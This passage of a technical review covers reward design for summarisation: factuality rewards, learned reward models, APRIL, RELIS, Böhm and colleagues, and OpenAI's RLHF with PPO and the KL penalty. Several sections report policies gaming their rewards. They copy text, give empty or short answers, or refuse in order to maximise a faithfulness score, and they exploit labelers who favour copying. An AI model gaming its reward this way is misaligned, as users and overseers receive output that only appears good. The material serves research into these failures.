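On XSum, training raised the AlignScore of BART, an older summarisation model, from 61.9 to 86.6. AlignScore measures factuality and was not used in training. A Llama model with three billion parameters rose from 86.1 to 88.7. GPT-4o mini compared summaries of 500 documents from each dataset for overall quality. On XSum, it preferred BART's summaries from after training to those from before 51% of the time, but Llama's only 42% of the time. On TL;DR, models trained on human preferences also beat the newly trained ones. In its explanations, GPT-4o mini favoured summaries with more detail, and the newly trained models had left out details to avoid mistakes.

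These results appear to conflict with those of Roit and colleagues, whose raters found the more faithful summaries better in other ways too. The difference may be due to how accurate the models were before reinforcement learning. Raters found only 27% of the supervised XSum summaries fully supported, so many of the details that the policy removed were probably false. When a model is already mostly accurate, training it to leave out doubtful details removes more true information. However, Ye and colleagues relied on an AI judge, and people might not value the extra detail as highly as it did.

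A reward can account for the trade-off between faithfulness and completeness. *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (2024) uses a language model to check each summary sentence for faithfulness and to compare the summary with a list of up to 16 key facts, which measures completeness and conciseness. The key facts come from the human reference summary, so the completeness score depends on what the writer of that summary chose to include.

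Copying is the other escape route, and the clearest measurements come from a related task, writing long answers to questions from retrieved passages. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, rewarded the proportion of an answer's sentences that a checker found supported. If $\rho$ is the proportion of sentences that are copied, and $s_c$ and $s_a$ are the proportions of copied and original sentences that are supported, the reward is

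$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a).$$

With $s_c = 0.95$ and $s_a = 0.80$, raising the copied share from 40% to 70% increases the reward from 0.86 to 0.905, although the model's own sentences are no more reliable. The table shows results for a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model. A sentence counts as empty if the checker accepts it based on the question alone. Exact match measures how often the expected short answers appear.

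| Training | Reward | Exact match | Words | Text copied (%) | Refusals (%) | Empty sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 |
| GRPO with copying penalty | 92.0 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 |

With plain GRPO, the model came close to the maximum reward by producing short, mostly copied answers. The KL penalty stopped the increase in copying, but refusals more than doubled. With the copying penalty, the model declined to answer most questions.

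Pham and colleagues' remedy gives a sentence credit only if it is not copied, adds information beyond the question, and is supported by the passages. GRPO then compares each sentence with all the other sentences sampled for that question, so a copied sentence can't benefit from being in a good answer. Across four models and five datasets, this reduced the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%. Human annotators confirmed the drop in errors. Two AI judges rated the complete answers about equal to those of the untrained models, and above those from every other training method in the study. Summaries would need a different test for empty sentences, because a summariser usually has no question to compare them with.

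## Rewards learned from human ratings of summaries

Scialom and colleagues used human ratings to weight three existing scores. Researchers can also train the whole reward function on ratings, so that it predicts how people will rate a summary instead of measuring overlap, entailment or answerable questions.

Peyrard and Gurevych (2018), in *Objective Function Learning to Match Human Judgements for Optimization-Based Summarization*, did this with data from two competitions in 2008 and 2009. More than 50 systems had summarised sets of ten news articles in at most 100 words. Assessors had given each summary a Pyramid score, which measures how much of the content of human-written summaries it contains, and a responsiveness rating for overall quality. Peyrard and Gurevych turned each summary $S$ into a list of features $\Phi(S)$, such as its number of sentences, how much it repeats itself and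 how closely its word frequencies match those of the articles. They then fitted a linear function $\theta_w(S) = w \cdot \Phi(S)$ to the human scores $h(S)$ by minimising

$$\sum_S \big(\theta_w(S) - h(S)\big)^2.$$

To summarise new articles, they used a genetic algorithm to search for the extract with the highest predicted score. The algorithm starts with a population of extracts and repeatedly combines and alters the best of them. It doesn't train a policy, but like reinforcement learning it finds whatever the function scores highly, whether or not it is a good summary.

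The function fitted to Pyramid scores predicted them better than any fixed formula in the study, with a rank correlation of 0.55 against 0.49. Yet maximising it produced worse summaries than maximising a fixed formula with the same search. Two annotators rated summaries of ten topics from each competition:

| What the search maximised | 2008 topics | 2009 topics |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula (match with the articles' word frequencies) | 3.99 | 3.89 |
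| Function fitted to Pyramid scores | 3.65 | 3.77 |
| Function fitted to responsiveness ratings | 3.78 | 3.88 |
| Function fitted to ROUGE-2 | 3.89 | 3.82 |
| Weighted sum of the three fitted functions | 4.09 | 4.03 |

Peyrard and Gurevych's explanation is that the rated summaries were too similar. Suppose they all had three to five sentences, and those with five scored slightly better. A linear function fitted to them would predict an even higher score for a summary made of fifteen sentence fragments, and the search would select it. To prevent this, the researchers generated extracts that covered the full range of every feature and scored them with ROUGE-2, which is crude but accurate enough to give the worst extracts low scores. Adding the function fitted to this data produced the best summaries in the study, although an established system that maximises coverage of frequent word pairs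 came close, at 4.03 and 3.91.

### Learning from one reader

Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2018), in *APRIL*, learned a separate reward for each set of articles by asking a reader to choose between pairs of extracts. The system fits a scoring function $U$ to these choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in score into a probability of preference:

$$P(y_i \succ y_j) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(U(y_j) - U(y_i)\big)}.$$

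If two extracts have equal scores, the reader has a 50% probability of choosing either one. A one-point lead raises the probability of choosing the higher-scoring extract to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Fitting the model means finding the $U$ that makes the reader's actual choices most probable.

Ten choices provide very little training data, so APRIL takes a weighted average of the learned score and Ryang and Abekawa's formula, which rewards relevance and penalises repetition. The learned score has a weight of 0.3 after ten choices and 0.7 after 100. APRIL then uses reinforcement learning to train a policy, and an extract's reward is the share of other extracts that it outranks. APRIL can train the policy on this reward 5,000 times without further input from the reader.

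Most of the tests of APRIL used a simulated reader, a program that picks whichever extract has the higher ROUGE scores. On news articles from the DUC 2004 competition, ten error-free choices raised ROUGE-1 from 37.2 to 41.0, and 100 raised it to 41.5. When the program often picked wrongly between extracts of similar quality, ROUGE-1 reached only 38.8 after ten choices and 39.1 after 100. All seven people who compared APRIL's summaries with those of an earlier interactive method preferred APRIL's on all three topics. But both systems had learned from the error-free program, so this comparison did not test learning from a person.

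A later study, *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2019), involved real readers because they want different things from a summary. A summary about the Kennedy assassination should mention Lee Harvey Oswald, but one about Kennedy's childhood probably shouldn't. Twelve people took an average of 43 seconds to choose between two summaries, compared with 102 seconds to mark the important word pairs in one. They agreed more with a ROUGE-based score, on a scale from 0 to 10, when the summaries' scores were further apart. Seven of the twelve chose the higher-scoring summary in a pair that differed by one point, and all twelve did in a pair that differed by five.

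Seven people then made ten choices on each of three topics and compared a summary based on those choices with one that ignored them. They preferred the summary based on their choices 15 times out of 21. Random guessing would produce a result at least this high about one time in 25. On one topic, four of the seven preferred the summary based on their choices, even though such summaries scored lower on average on the ROUGE-based measure.

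### Learning to predict ROUGE

Questioning a reader about every topic is impractical for most uses. In *Reward Learning for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Extractive Document Summarisation*, Gao, Meyer and colleagues (2019) learned the reward in advance, but still trained a new policy for each set of articles. Their system, RELIS, learns from 100,000 pairs of random extracts to predict which extract in a pair has the higher ROUGE score. It uses only features of the extract and the articles, so it can reward extracts from new articles that have no reference summary.

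The ranking learned by RELIS correlated with the true ROUGE ranking at 0.56 to 0.62 on three DUC datasets, compared with 0.30 to 0.37 for Rioux and colleagues' formula. Replacing that formula with the learned reward, while keeping the same reinforcement learning algorithm, raised ROUGE-1 by just over two points on each dataset, but nobody rated the summaries. Learning the reward took two seconds per set of articles, while training a competing neural system took 810. RELIS took longer to summarise a new set (34 seconds against the neural system's seven) because it has to train a policy each time.

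The paper also proves a guarantee. Rank all $N$ possible extracts from 1 (worst) to $N$ (best). Suppose that the learned ranking puts no extract more than $\epsilon$ places from its true rank, and that the policy's expected rank under the learned ranking is within $\delta$ of the maximum. That expected rank is then at least $N - \delta$, and the true one can be at most $\epsilon$ lower, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true rank}] \ge N - \delta - \epsilon.$$

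$\epsilon$ is the largest error on any extract, so a single misranked extract can weaken the guarantee. An average set of articles in the 2004 data has 265 sentences, and there are about 200 million ways to pick four of them. If the reward puts just one extract from the middle of the true ranking at the top, $\epsilon$ is about 100 million and the theorem guarantees only average quality. A good correlation on a sample of extracts cannot rule out such an error, which is why Peyrard and Gurevych's functions could predict human scores well and still produce poor summaries.

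### A reward model from 2,500 rated summaries

In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), Böhm, Gao and colleagues trained a neural network on human ratings and used its output as the reward for reinforcement learning. They took the ratings from Chaganty and colleagues, whose crowd workers had judged five summaries of each of 500 CNN/DailyMail articles, one from each of four systems plus the published highlights.

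Böhm and colleagues first checked how well existing metrics matched these ratings. They called a summary good if it averaged at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and ranked in the top two of the five for its article. For each score, the table gives its summary-level rank correlation with the ratings, the percentage of summaries it selected that were good, and the percentage of good summaries it selected.

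| Score | Correlation | Picks that were good (%) | Good summaries picked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.290 | 39 | 43 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.259 | 41 | 44 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.274 | 39 | 43 |
| METEOR | 0.305 | 41 | 44 |
| BERT similarity to the reference | 0.312 | 44 | 48 |
| Learned, with Peyrard and Gurevych's features | 0.177 | 27 | 31 |
| Learned, with BERT, regression loss | 0.487 | 54 | 60 |
| Learned, with BERT, preference loss | 0.505 | 56 | 61 |

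More than half of the summaries that each fixed metric selected were not good. ROUGE-1 selected 43% of the good summaries, while random choice would have selected 40%, assuming that each metric selected its two highest-scoring summaries of each article.

These figures are somewhat unfair to ROUGE because the workers judged only the writing, not the choice of content. For the same reason, the learned reward was not directly trained to recognise which facts matter.

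The best reward model uses BERT, the language model behind BERTScore, to turn the article into 1,024 numbers and the summary into another 1,024. A small network with one hidden layer takes all 2,048 numbers as input and outputs the reward. The reward model needs no reference summary, so it can score summaries of any article. Böhm and colleagues trained only the small network and left BERT unchanged, because 2,500 examples were too few to adjust such a large model.

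### Predicting ratings or predicting preferences

They tried two ways of training the reward model. With $R^*(x, y)$ for the average human rating of summary $y$ of article $x$, and $R(x, y)$ for the model's output, the regression loss for one summary is

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \big(R^*(x, y) - R(x, y)\big)^2.$$

The preference loss takes two summaries of the same article, $y^+$ with the higher human rating and $y^-$ with the lower, and applies the Bradley–Terry model:

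$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\log \frac{\exp R(x, y^+)}{\exp R(x, y^+) + \exp R(x, y^-)}.$$

Five summaries per article make ten pairs, so the 500 articles supply up to 5,000.

The regression and preference losses can rank reward models differently. Suppose people rated two summaries 0.8 and 0.6. One model predicts 0.3 and 0.1, and another predicts 0.70 and 0.75. The regression loss, measured as average squared error, is 0.25 for the first model and only 0.016 for the second, even though the second puts the summaries in the wrong order. The preference loss is lower for the first model, at 0.60 compared with 0.72. The first model is also better for reinforcement learning, because subtracting a baseline removes any error that is the same for every summary of an article.

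The choice of loss made little difference. The preference loss raised the correlation from 0.487 to 0.505, which was not a statistically significant gain according to the supplement to *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*. The text encoder mattered much more. With the preference loss, replacing BERT with a network similar to the one in REFRESH lowered the correlation to 0.318, slightly below the 0.329 reached by the best fixed metric in the full study, a sentence-similarity score. Most of the improvement therefore depended on what BERT had learned about language before it saw any ratings.

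Böhm and colleagues tested the reward model on summaries left out of its training, but the five summaries of every article came from the same five sources. A model could therefore get a fair correlation with human ratings by recognising each source's style and predicting that source's average rating, without judging the individual summary. A stricter test is to train a new summariser on the reward and ask people to judge its summaries.

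### What readers thought of the trained summarisers

The first experiment used an extractive summariser. Like RELIS, it trained a new policy for each article, with a neural network to predict the final reward from a partial extract. Five people rated its extracts of 30 test articles from 1 to 3 for how informative and concise they were. They also rated extracts from REFRESH and from Chen and Bansal's extractor, both trained with ROUGE rewards.

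| System | ROUGE-1 | Average rating | Highest rating, including ties (% of articles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 39.6 | 2.52 | 70.0 |
| REFRESH | 40.0 | 2.27 | 33.3 |
| Chen and Bansal's extractor | 41.5 | 1.66 | 6.7 |

The order of the ratings is the reverse of the order of the ROUGE scores. Böhm and colleagues suggest that Chen and Bansal's extractor gained ROUGE points from length, since its extracts averaged 94.5 tokens, compared with about 85 for the other two systems. It also selected duplicate sentences for four of the 30 articles, and raters gave those extracts an average of only 1.2. But leaving out those four would raise its average rating only to about 1.73, so duplicates explain little of the gap.

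In the winning system, Böhm and colleagues supplemented the learned reward with a bonus of 0.5 for each of the article's first three sentences that an extract included. They chose the size of this bonus by trying several values and reading the results. In the supplement's plots, the learned reward for the rated summaries runs from roughly 3.5 to 5. If training used the same scale, the bonus of 1.5 for including all three sentences was about as large as the gap between the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring of those summaries. Readers tend to like opening sentences, as the ratings of lead-3 in other studies show, and the reward model had learned from ratings that ignored content. The bonus may therefore have determined much of what the system included. The study didn't test the system without the bonus or compare it with lead-3, so the contribution of the learned reward is uncertain.

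The second experiment had no such bonus. Böhm and colleagues took Chen and Bansal's complete system, which selects sentences and then rewrites them, and retrained only the sentence selector. They replaced the ROUGE reward for each new sentence with the increase it produced in the learned reward for the whole summary. Three people rated summaries of 20 articles, this time also considering grammar and faithfulness.

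| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Average rating | Preferred (% of articles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 40.9 | 17.8 | 38.5 | 1.75 | 15 |
| Learned | 39.2 | 17.4 | 37.5 | 2.20 | 75 |

This comparison is more convincing because both versions used the same kind of network and the same frozen rewriter. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.006), even with only 20 articles. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of using human ratings instead of ROUGE, because the two rewards also differ in how they treat repetition. Chen and Bansal's reward compares each sentence with the highlight in the same position, regardless of whether the summary has already made the same point. The learned reward scores the summary as a whole. Six of the 20 summaries from the ROUGE-trained version contained redundant sentences, compared with two of the 20 from the version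 trained on the learned reward. Rewarding each sentence for its contribution to the ROUGE score of the whole summary, as Henß and colleagues had done, might have removed some of that repetition without any human ratings.

The new version also used the length of the reference summary. It stopped adding sentences once its own summary was 1.2 times as long, so the policy did not have to learn when to stop.

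Some summaries still contained false statements. One article reported that the boxer Floyd Mayweather had been almost two hours late for a workout and that his opponent, Manny Pacquiao, had promised to be on time, but the summary attributed the promise to Mayweather. The rewriting network was frozen, so the reward could discourage such mistakes only by steering the selector away from sentences that the rewriter would garble. The reward model would first have to detect the mistake, which is difficult for a model that compresses the article and the summary separately and never compares them word by word. The raters gave a single score for overall quality, so the study doesn't show whether the learned reward made summaries more or less faithful.

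Böhm and colleagues point out that they used ratings for summaries of only 500 articles, while supervised systems learn from 287,000 articles with reference summaries. This comparison slightly understates how much data the method needs, since the rewriter had already learned from those references. But the ratings changed which sentences the system chose, and readers clearly preferred the resulting summaries.

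### A good reward and a good metric

Böhm and colleagues distinguish a good reward from a good evaluation metric. A metric should rank summaries correctly at every level of quality, whether they are extractive or abstractive and whatever kind of text they summarise. A reward can be specific to one task, and it mainly needs to separate the best summaries from the mediocre and bad ones.

Their reward model was certainly specialised. Gao, Zhao and Eger (2020), in *SUPERT*, tested it on summaries of ten articles each from the 2008 and 2009 competitions. It was close to useless there, with summary-level correlations with Pyramid scores (Kendall's tau) of 0.001 for 2008 and 0.031 for 2009. ROUGE-1, which had the advantage of four reference summaries, reached 0.50 and 0.53. Even a simple comparison of the summary's words with the articles' words reached 0.24 and 0.29. The reward model may have failed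 because the task was different, or because Pyramid scores measure content and it had learned from judgements of writing.

A reward model can be inaccurate on texts that its policy will never produce, but it must give bad summaries low rewards. A policy in training may try thousands of bad summaries, and it will learn to write any that earn a high reward. A metric can be less accurate on very bad summaries, because most finished systems rarely write them. The supplement to Böhm and colleagues' paper reports that summaries with the lowest human rating received rewards spread fairly evenly across the range, because the training data contained few bad examples. Peyrard and Gurevych had dealt with this problem by adding deliberately extreme extracts to the training data, and the supplement likewise recommends a wide variety of summaries.

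Reward models and metrics have since partly swapped roles. Developers now use reward models to train general-purpose assistants, and Gehrmann describes reward models as broad tools that must score many kinds of task, while metrics tend to specialise in a single quality. Reward models also need far more human judgements than the 2,500 that Böhm and colleagues had, and Stiennon and colleagues set out to collect more for summarisation.

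## Reward models trained on human comparisons

In 2019 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI ran two projects that asked people to compare summaries instead of rating them. Each project used more than 20 times as many human judgements as Böhm and colleagues had. The 2019 policies mostly learned to copy sentences from the document. The 2020 policies wrote new sentences, and people preferred their summaries to those that Reddit users had written for their own posts. The two projects trained their policies in nearly the same way but collected judgements very differently.

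The method follows *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which a person watched two short clips of a simulated agent and picked the one that showed better behaviour. For summaries, it has four steps:

1. One or more models write several summaries of each document.
2. People choose the best one.
3. A reward model learns to predict their choices.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to raise the reward model's score, minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started from.

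### From choices to scores

People compare summaries more consistently than they rate them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes an earlier version of the project that asked labelers for ratings from 1 to 10. Two good labelers would often use the scale differently, and their standards drifted as the policy's summaries changed. If most ratings were 7 or 8, a labeler could also pass the quality checks without reading carefully.

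The reward model is a language model. Stiennon and colleagues took a copy of their supervised summariser and added an output layer that produces a single number, the score $r(x, y)$. The model reads the post and the summary as one text, so it can compare them word by word, which Böhm and colleagues' model could not do. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the system from scratch in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* and explained that only the number at the summary's end marker counts as the score. The numbers at earlier words are almost always negative and are meaningless, because training never uses them.

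As in APRIL, the Bradley–Terry model links the scores to people's choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives it by giving each summary a strength $e^{r}$, whose share of the two strengths is the probability that a person prefers that summary:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

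If two summaries score 1.2 and 0.4, their strengths are 3.32 and 1.49, and the predicted probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring one is $3.32/4.81$, or 69%. With $y^+$ for the summary the labeler chose and $y^-$ for the other, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big).$$

This is a shorter form of Böhm and colleagues' preference loss. In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the labeler chose the higher-scoring summary and 1.17 if the labeler chose the other. Training on this loss raises the chosen summary's score and lowers the other's. The gradient for each score has magnitude 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, and it is close to zero for pairs that the model already ranks correctly and confidently.

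The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between the two summaries' scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. Stiennon and colleagues therefore shifted the scores so that the reference summaries averaged zero.

The formula assumes that people almost never choose the worse of two summaries that differ greatly in quality. Labelers sometimes make mistakes even on easy cases, so *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* adjusts its predictions to allow for a constant error rate.

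Ziegler and colleagues had labelers pick the best of four summaries to get more information from each reading of a document. The probability of choosing summary $b$ is its strength divided by the total strength of all four, and the loss is again the negative logarithm of that probability.

### Updating the policy with PPO

Both projects trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. A large model is slow to generate a batch of summaries, so using each batch for only one update is wasteful. But the ordinary policy gradient is correct only for the policy that generated the samples, and Schulman and colleagues found that repeated updates on the same samples often changed the policy so much that they ruined it.

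PPO keeps track of how far each word's probability has moved since the policy wrote the batch. Write $\rho_t$ for the ratio of the word's current probability to its old one, and $A_t$ for its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big),$$

where clip replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. The usual $\epsilon$ is 0.2.

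Suppose a word had a probability of 0.10 and an advantage of $+1$. As its probability rises to 0.12, the objective rises from 1 to 1.2. Above 0.12 the objective is flat, so raising the word's probability further brings no gain. With an advantage of $-1$, lowering the probability brings no gain below 0.08. PPO takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped values, which matters when updates for other words have moved this word's probability the wrong way. If the word with the positive advantage has dropped to 0.05, the ratio is 0.5 and the clipped ratio is 0.8. PPO uses 0.5, so the objective still improves as the probability recovers. Clipping removes the incentive for the ratio to leave the range but doesn't force it to stay inside. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about this objective.

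Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $-0.39$ without clipping. The two OpenAI projects used each batch of summaries four times.

The advantage comes from the value network's predictions of the final reward. If $V_t$ is the prediction before word $t$ and $r_t$ is any reward that arrives with that word, then

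$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Stiennon and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.95. Suppose the value network predicts a reward of 1.0 until the policy writes an invented name, then predicts 0.3 for the rest of the summary, and the reward model gives the finished summary 0.3. The name gets an advantage of $-0.7$, the word before it gets $-0.67$, the word ten places before it gets $-0.42$, and the words after it get 0.

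Using a value network partly solves the problem that every word of a summary gets the same credit or blame, provided that the network detects mistakes in the summary. Stiennon and colleagues initialised it as a copy of the reward model, which gave it some ability to detect mistakes from the first update.

### The KL penalty

Clipping limits how far the policy moves on one batch, but many small steps can still take it a long way. The KL penalty limits the total distance from the starting model. The full reward for a summary is

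$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $p_0$ is the starting model. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own summaries is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the penalty its name.

Ziegler and colleagues used $\beta = 0.03$ on TL;DR, so a summary with a log ratio of 20 would have 0.6 subtracted from its reward. A log ratio of 20 means that the policy is 485 million times more likely than the starting model to write that exact summary, but for a summary of 40 tokens this is an average increase of only 65% in the probability of each token. With the $\beta$ of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used, the penalty would be 1.0. The change would then increase the total reward only if the reward model scored the new summary more than one point higher, and a one-point lead on the Bradley–Terry scale means winning 73% of comparisons.

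The penalty keeps the policy from always writing one kind of summary and from moving to text so unlike the reward model's training data that the scores are meaningless. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without the penalty to continue stories in a positive tone, with a classifier of product reviews as the reward, and it wrote strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

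The penalty offers much less protection against fluent mistakes. The policy that maximises $R$ on average is

$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If the starting model is equally likely to write the two summaries that score 1.2 and 0.4, the best policy with $\beta = 0.05$ is $e^{16}$, or nearly nine million, times as likely to write the higher-scoring one. Yet the reward model predicts that 31% of people would choose the other. Doubling a summary's probability from 0.5 to 1 adds only $0.05 \ln 2$, or 0.035, to the penalty. The penalty is large only for text that the starting model would hardly ever write. Real policies don't reach this optimum. In the story task, Ziegler and colleagues found that a policy was still well short of it after two million samples.

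A bug in the same project shows that the penalty can keep text fluent even when the reward is wrong. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, but a second sign error left the penalty working as intended. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy learned to write only sexually explicit text, in natural English. Training ran to the end because the researchers were asleep and didn't notice the problem.

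### Policies that learned to copy

Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, on 60,000 labels for each summarisation dataset. Their main policies had no supervised training on reference summaries. Each policy received the first 500 tokens of a document, followed by "TL;DR:", and generated up to 75 tokens.

The researchers collected the labels online, during training, because a reward model trained only on the starting model's summaries might score later ones badly. Freelancers working through Scale AI compared summaries from the latest version of the policy, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times as the labels came in.

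After training ended, three labelers compared summaries of each of 1,024 documents. The table gives the percentage of documents for which most labelers preferred the policy's summary.

| Policy compared with | TL;DR | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before any fine-tuning | 96 | 91 |
| Supervised model | 97 | 80 |
| Reference summaries | 96 | 84 |
| Supervised model, then reinforcement learning | 80 | 74 |
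| Policy trained on labels collected in advance | 64 | 65 |
| Lead-3 | 45 | 40 |

The policies had mostly learned to extract, which makes it less remarkable that a fairly small model beat the human-written summaries 96% of the time. They copied whole sentences 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% on CNN/DailyMail, although nothing in the network's design favoured copying. Starting reinforcement learning from a supervised model reduced these rates to 6% and 30%.

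The copying was somewhat selective. On TL;DR, 28% of summaries began with the first three words of the post, but only 0.2% did so when the post opened with something like "hi" or "okay". GPT-2 already skipped such openings before training, so the reward model may have learned little more than to reward copied sentences.

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. They had told labelers to penalise unsupported information but had said nothing against copying, and OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives the same reason. GPT-2 already copied sometimes, and those summaries were accurate, so training reinforced copying. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 26 of the policy's TL;DR summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for the supervised model.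 The model trained with supervised learning and then reinforcement learning did little better, at 11 and 20, because it often swapped names or merged sentences wrongly when it paraphrased.

Labelers also preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people, which accuracy doesn't explain. The other explanation is that some labelers mainly looked for copying, because checking whether a sentence appears in the document is quick and lets them get through many comparisons. Online collection made this hard to catch in time, because the reward model might already have learned from a poor labeler's choices before the system identified that labeler.

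The agreement figures support this explanation. Two of the researchers labelled 100 of the TL;DR comparisons and chose the same summary 61% of the time, compared with 25% expected from random choices among four. Labelers agreed with each other 46% of the time, but with the researchers only 38% of the time. The labelers seem to have shared a standard that differed from the researchers', though the figures involving researchers have margins of error of about five points.

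Another clue to labelling quality is that the labelers preferred lead-3, the first three sentences of the text, to the user's own summary of a Reddit post 97% of the time, but Stiennon and colleagues' labelers, who had far more training, later rated simple extractive methods poorly on the same dataset. On news, both groups preferred lead-3 to the reference summaries, so preferring copied news sentences isn't in itself a sign of careless labelling.

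Reinforcement learning had successfully optimized these policies, since the labelers who supplied the reward strongly preferred their summaries. Ziegler and colleagues still considered the outcome a mismatch between the quality they wanted and the quality the labelers had judged. ROUGE scores partly supported their view, because they reversed the labelers' ranking on news. Averaged over ROUGE's three versions, the supervised model trained further by reinforcement learning scored 31.6 and the copying policy scored 28.7.

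### Better judgements and larger models

Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2019 project, collected comparisons in large batches rather than online. They sent out a batch of comparisons, retrained the reward model on everything collected so far, trained a policy against the fixed reward model, and included the new policy's summaries in a later batch. This gave them time to check the labels before using them.

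They also worked much more closely with the labelers. During paid training, new recruits saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why, and only those who were fast and accurate enough stayed. Before seeing a post, labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post. They then used a nine-point scale to show which summary was better and how confident they were. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, discussed disagreements in video calls and dismissed the weakest performers.

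On pairs of summaries from a supervised model, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2019, because random choices between two summaries would agree 50% of the time. But in 2019 labelers had agreed with researchers far less often than researchers agreed with one another, and now they agreed at least as often.

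Even careful judges often disagreed, and agreement dropped to about 65% when both summaries came from the same reinforcement-learning policy. Taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one judgement per pair to cover more pairs. Discarding low-confidence judgements and the work of less reliable labelers generally made the reward model worse.

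The final dataset has 64,832 comparisons. The first reward model was trained on about 10,800 of them, all involving reference summaries or summaries from an early supervised model. Later batches included thousands of summaries from reinforcement-learning policies, so the final reward model was trained on the kind of text it would have to score.

The models were also larger, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and reinforcement learning started from a supervised summariser. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of better labels from those of scale and a different starting point. The starting point could matter, since supervised training had already reduced copying in 2019.

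### What people thought of the summaries

Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger and around 70% for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy.

Length accounts for some of the policies' advantage, because they learned to write summaries near the 48-token limit. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts a labeler's preference based on which systems wrote the two summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting this logarithm to zero estimates the result for summaries of equal length. With this correction, the larger policy's preference rate dropped to about 65%, and its lead over the supervised model of the same size shrank by about a third.

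One post shows how the extra words can add detail. A 20-year-old asked for advice about a first-ever date, involving a half-hour bicycle ride to the beach. The supervised model's summary mentioned a date at the beach with a girl the writer had recently met. The policy's longer summary mentioned that this was a first date and that they would be cycling, but it also ended with an uninformative "Thanks!"

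Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The larger policy beat the supervised models on all four, most clearly on coverage. It received the top overall rating for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the references.

The improvement didn't come from copying. Stiennon and colleagues found that 46% of the word pairs in the larger policy's summaries also appeared in the post in the same order, compared with 49% for the supervised model.

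Ziegler and colleagues had warned that it is risky to evaluate a policy with the same labelers who trained it, because the policy can learn their quirks. Stiennon and colleagues' evaluation has this weakness, but researchers agreed with the labelers' final judgements 73% of the time, as often as labelers agreed with one another. This evaluation is better evidence than the 2019 result, even though labelers preferred the policy's summaries to the references much less often.

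### Moving from Reddit to news

Stiennon and colleagues also tested the Reddit-trained policy on CNN/DailyMail articles without further training. Labelers rated summaries from 1 to 7. The last column gives the estimated rise in a system's rating for every extra 100 characters.

| Summaries | Average length (characters) | Rating | Gain per 100 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised on Reddit, 6.7B | 127 | 4.41 | 0.38 |
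| Human feedback on Reddit, 6.7B | 175 | 5.25 | 0.87 |
| Supervised on news, 6.7B | 300 | 5.40 | 0.37 |
| References | 314 | 5.54 | 0.14 |
| T5, supervised on news, 11B | 316 | 5.92 | 0.30 |

The policy's summaries were a little over half as long as those of a model of the same size trained on news references, but scored within 0.15 points of them. Some of what the policy learned from comparisons therefore carried over to a different kind of text.

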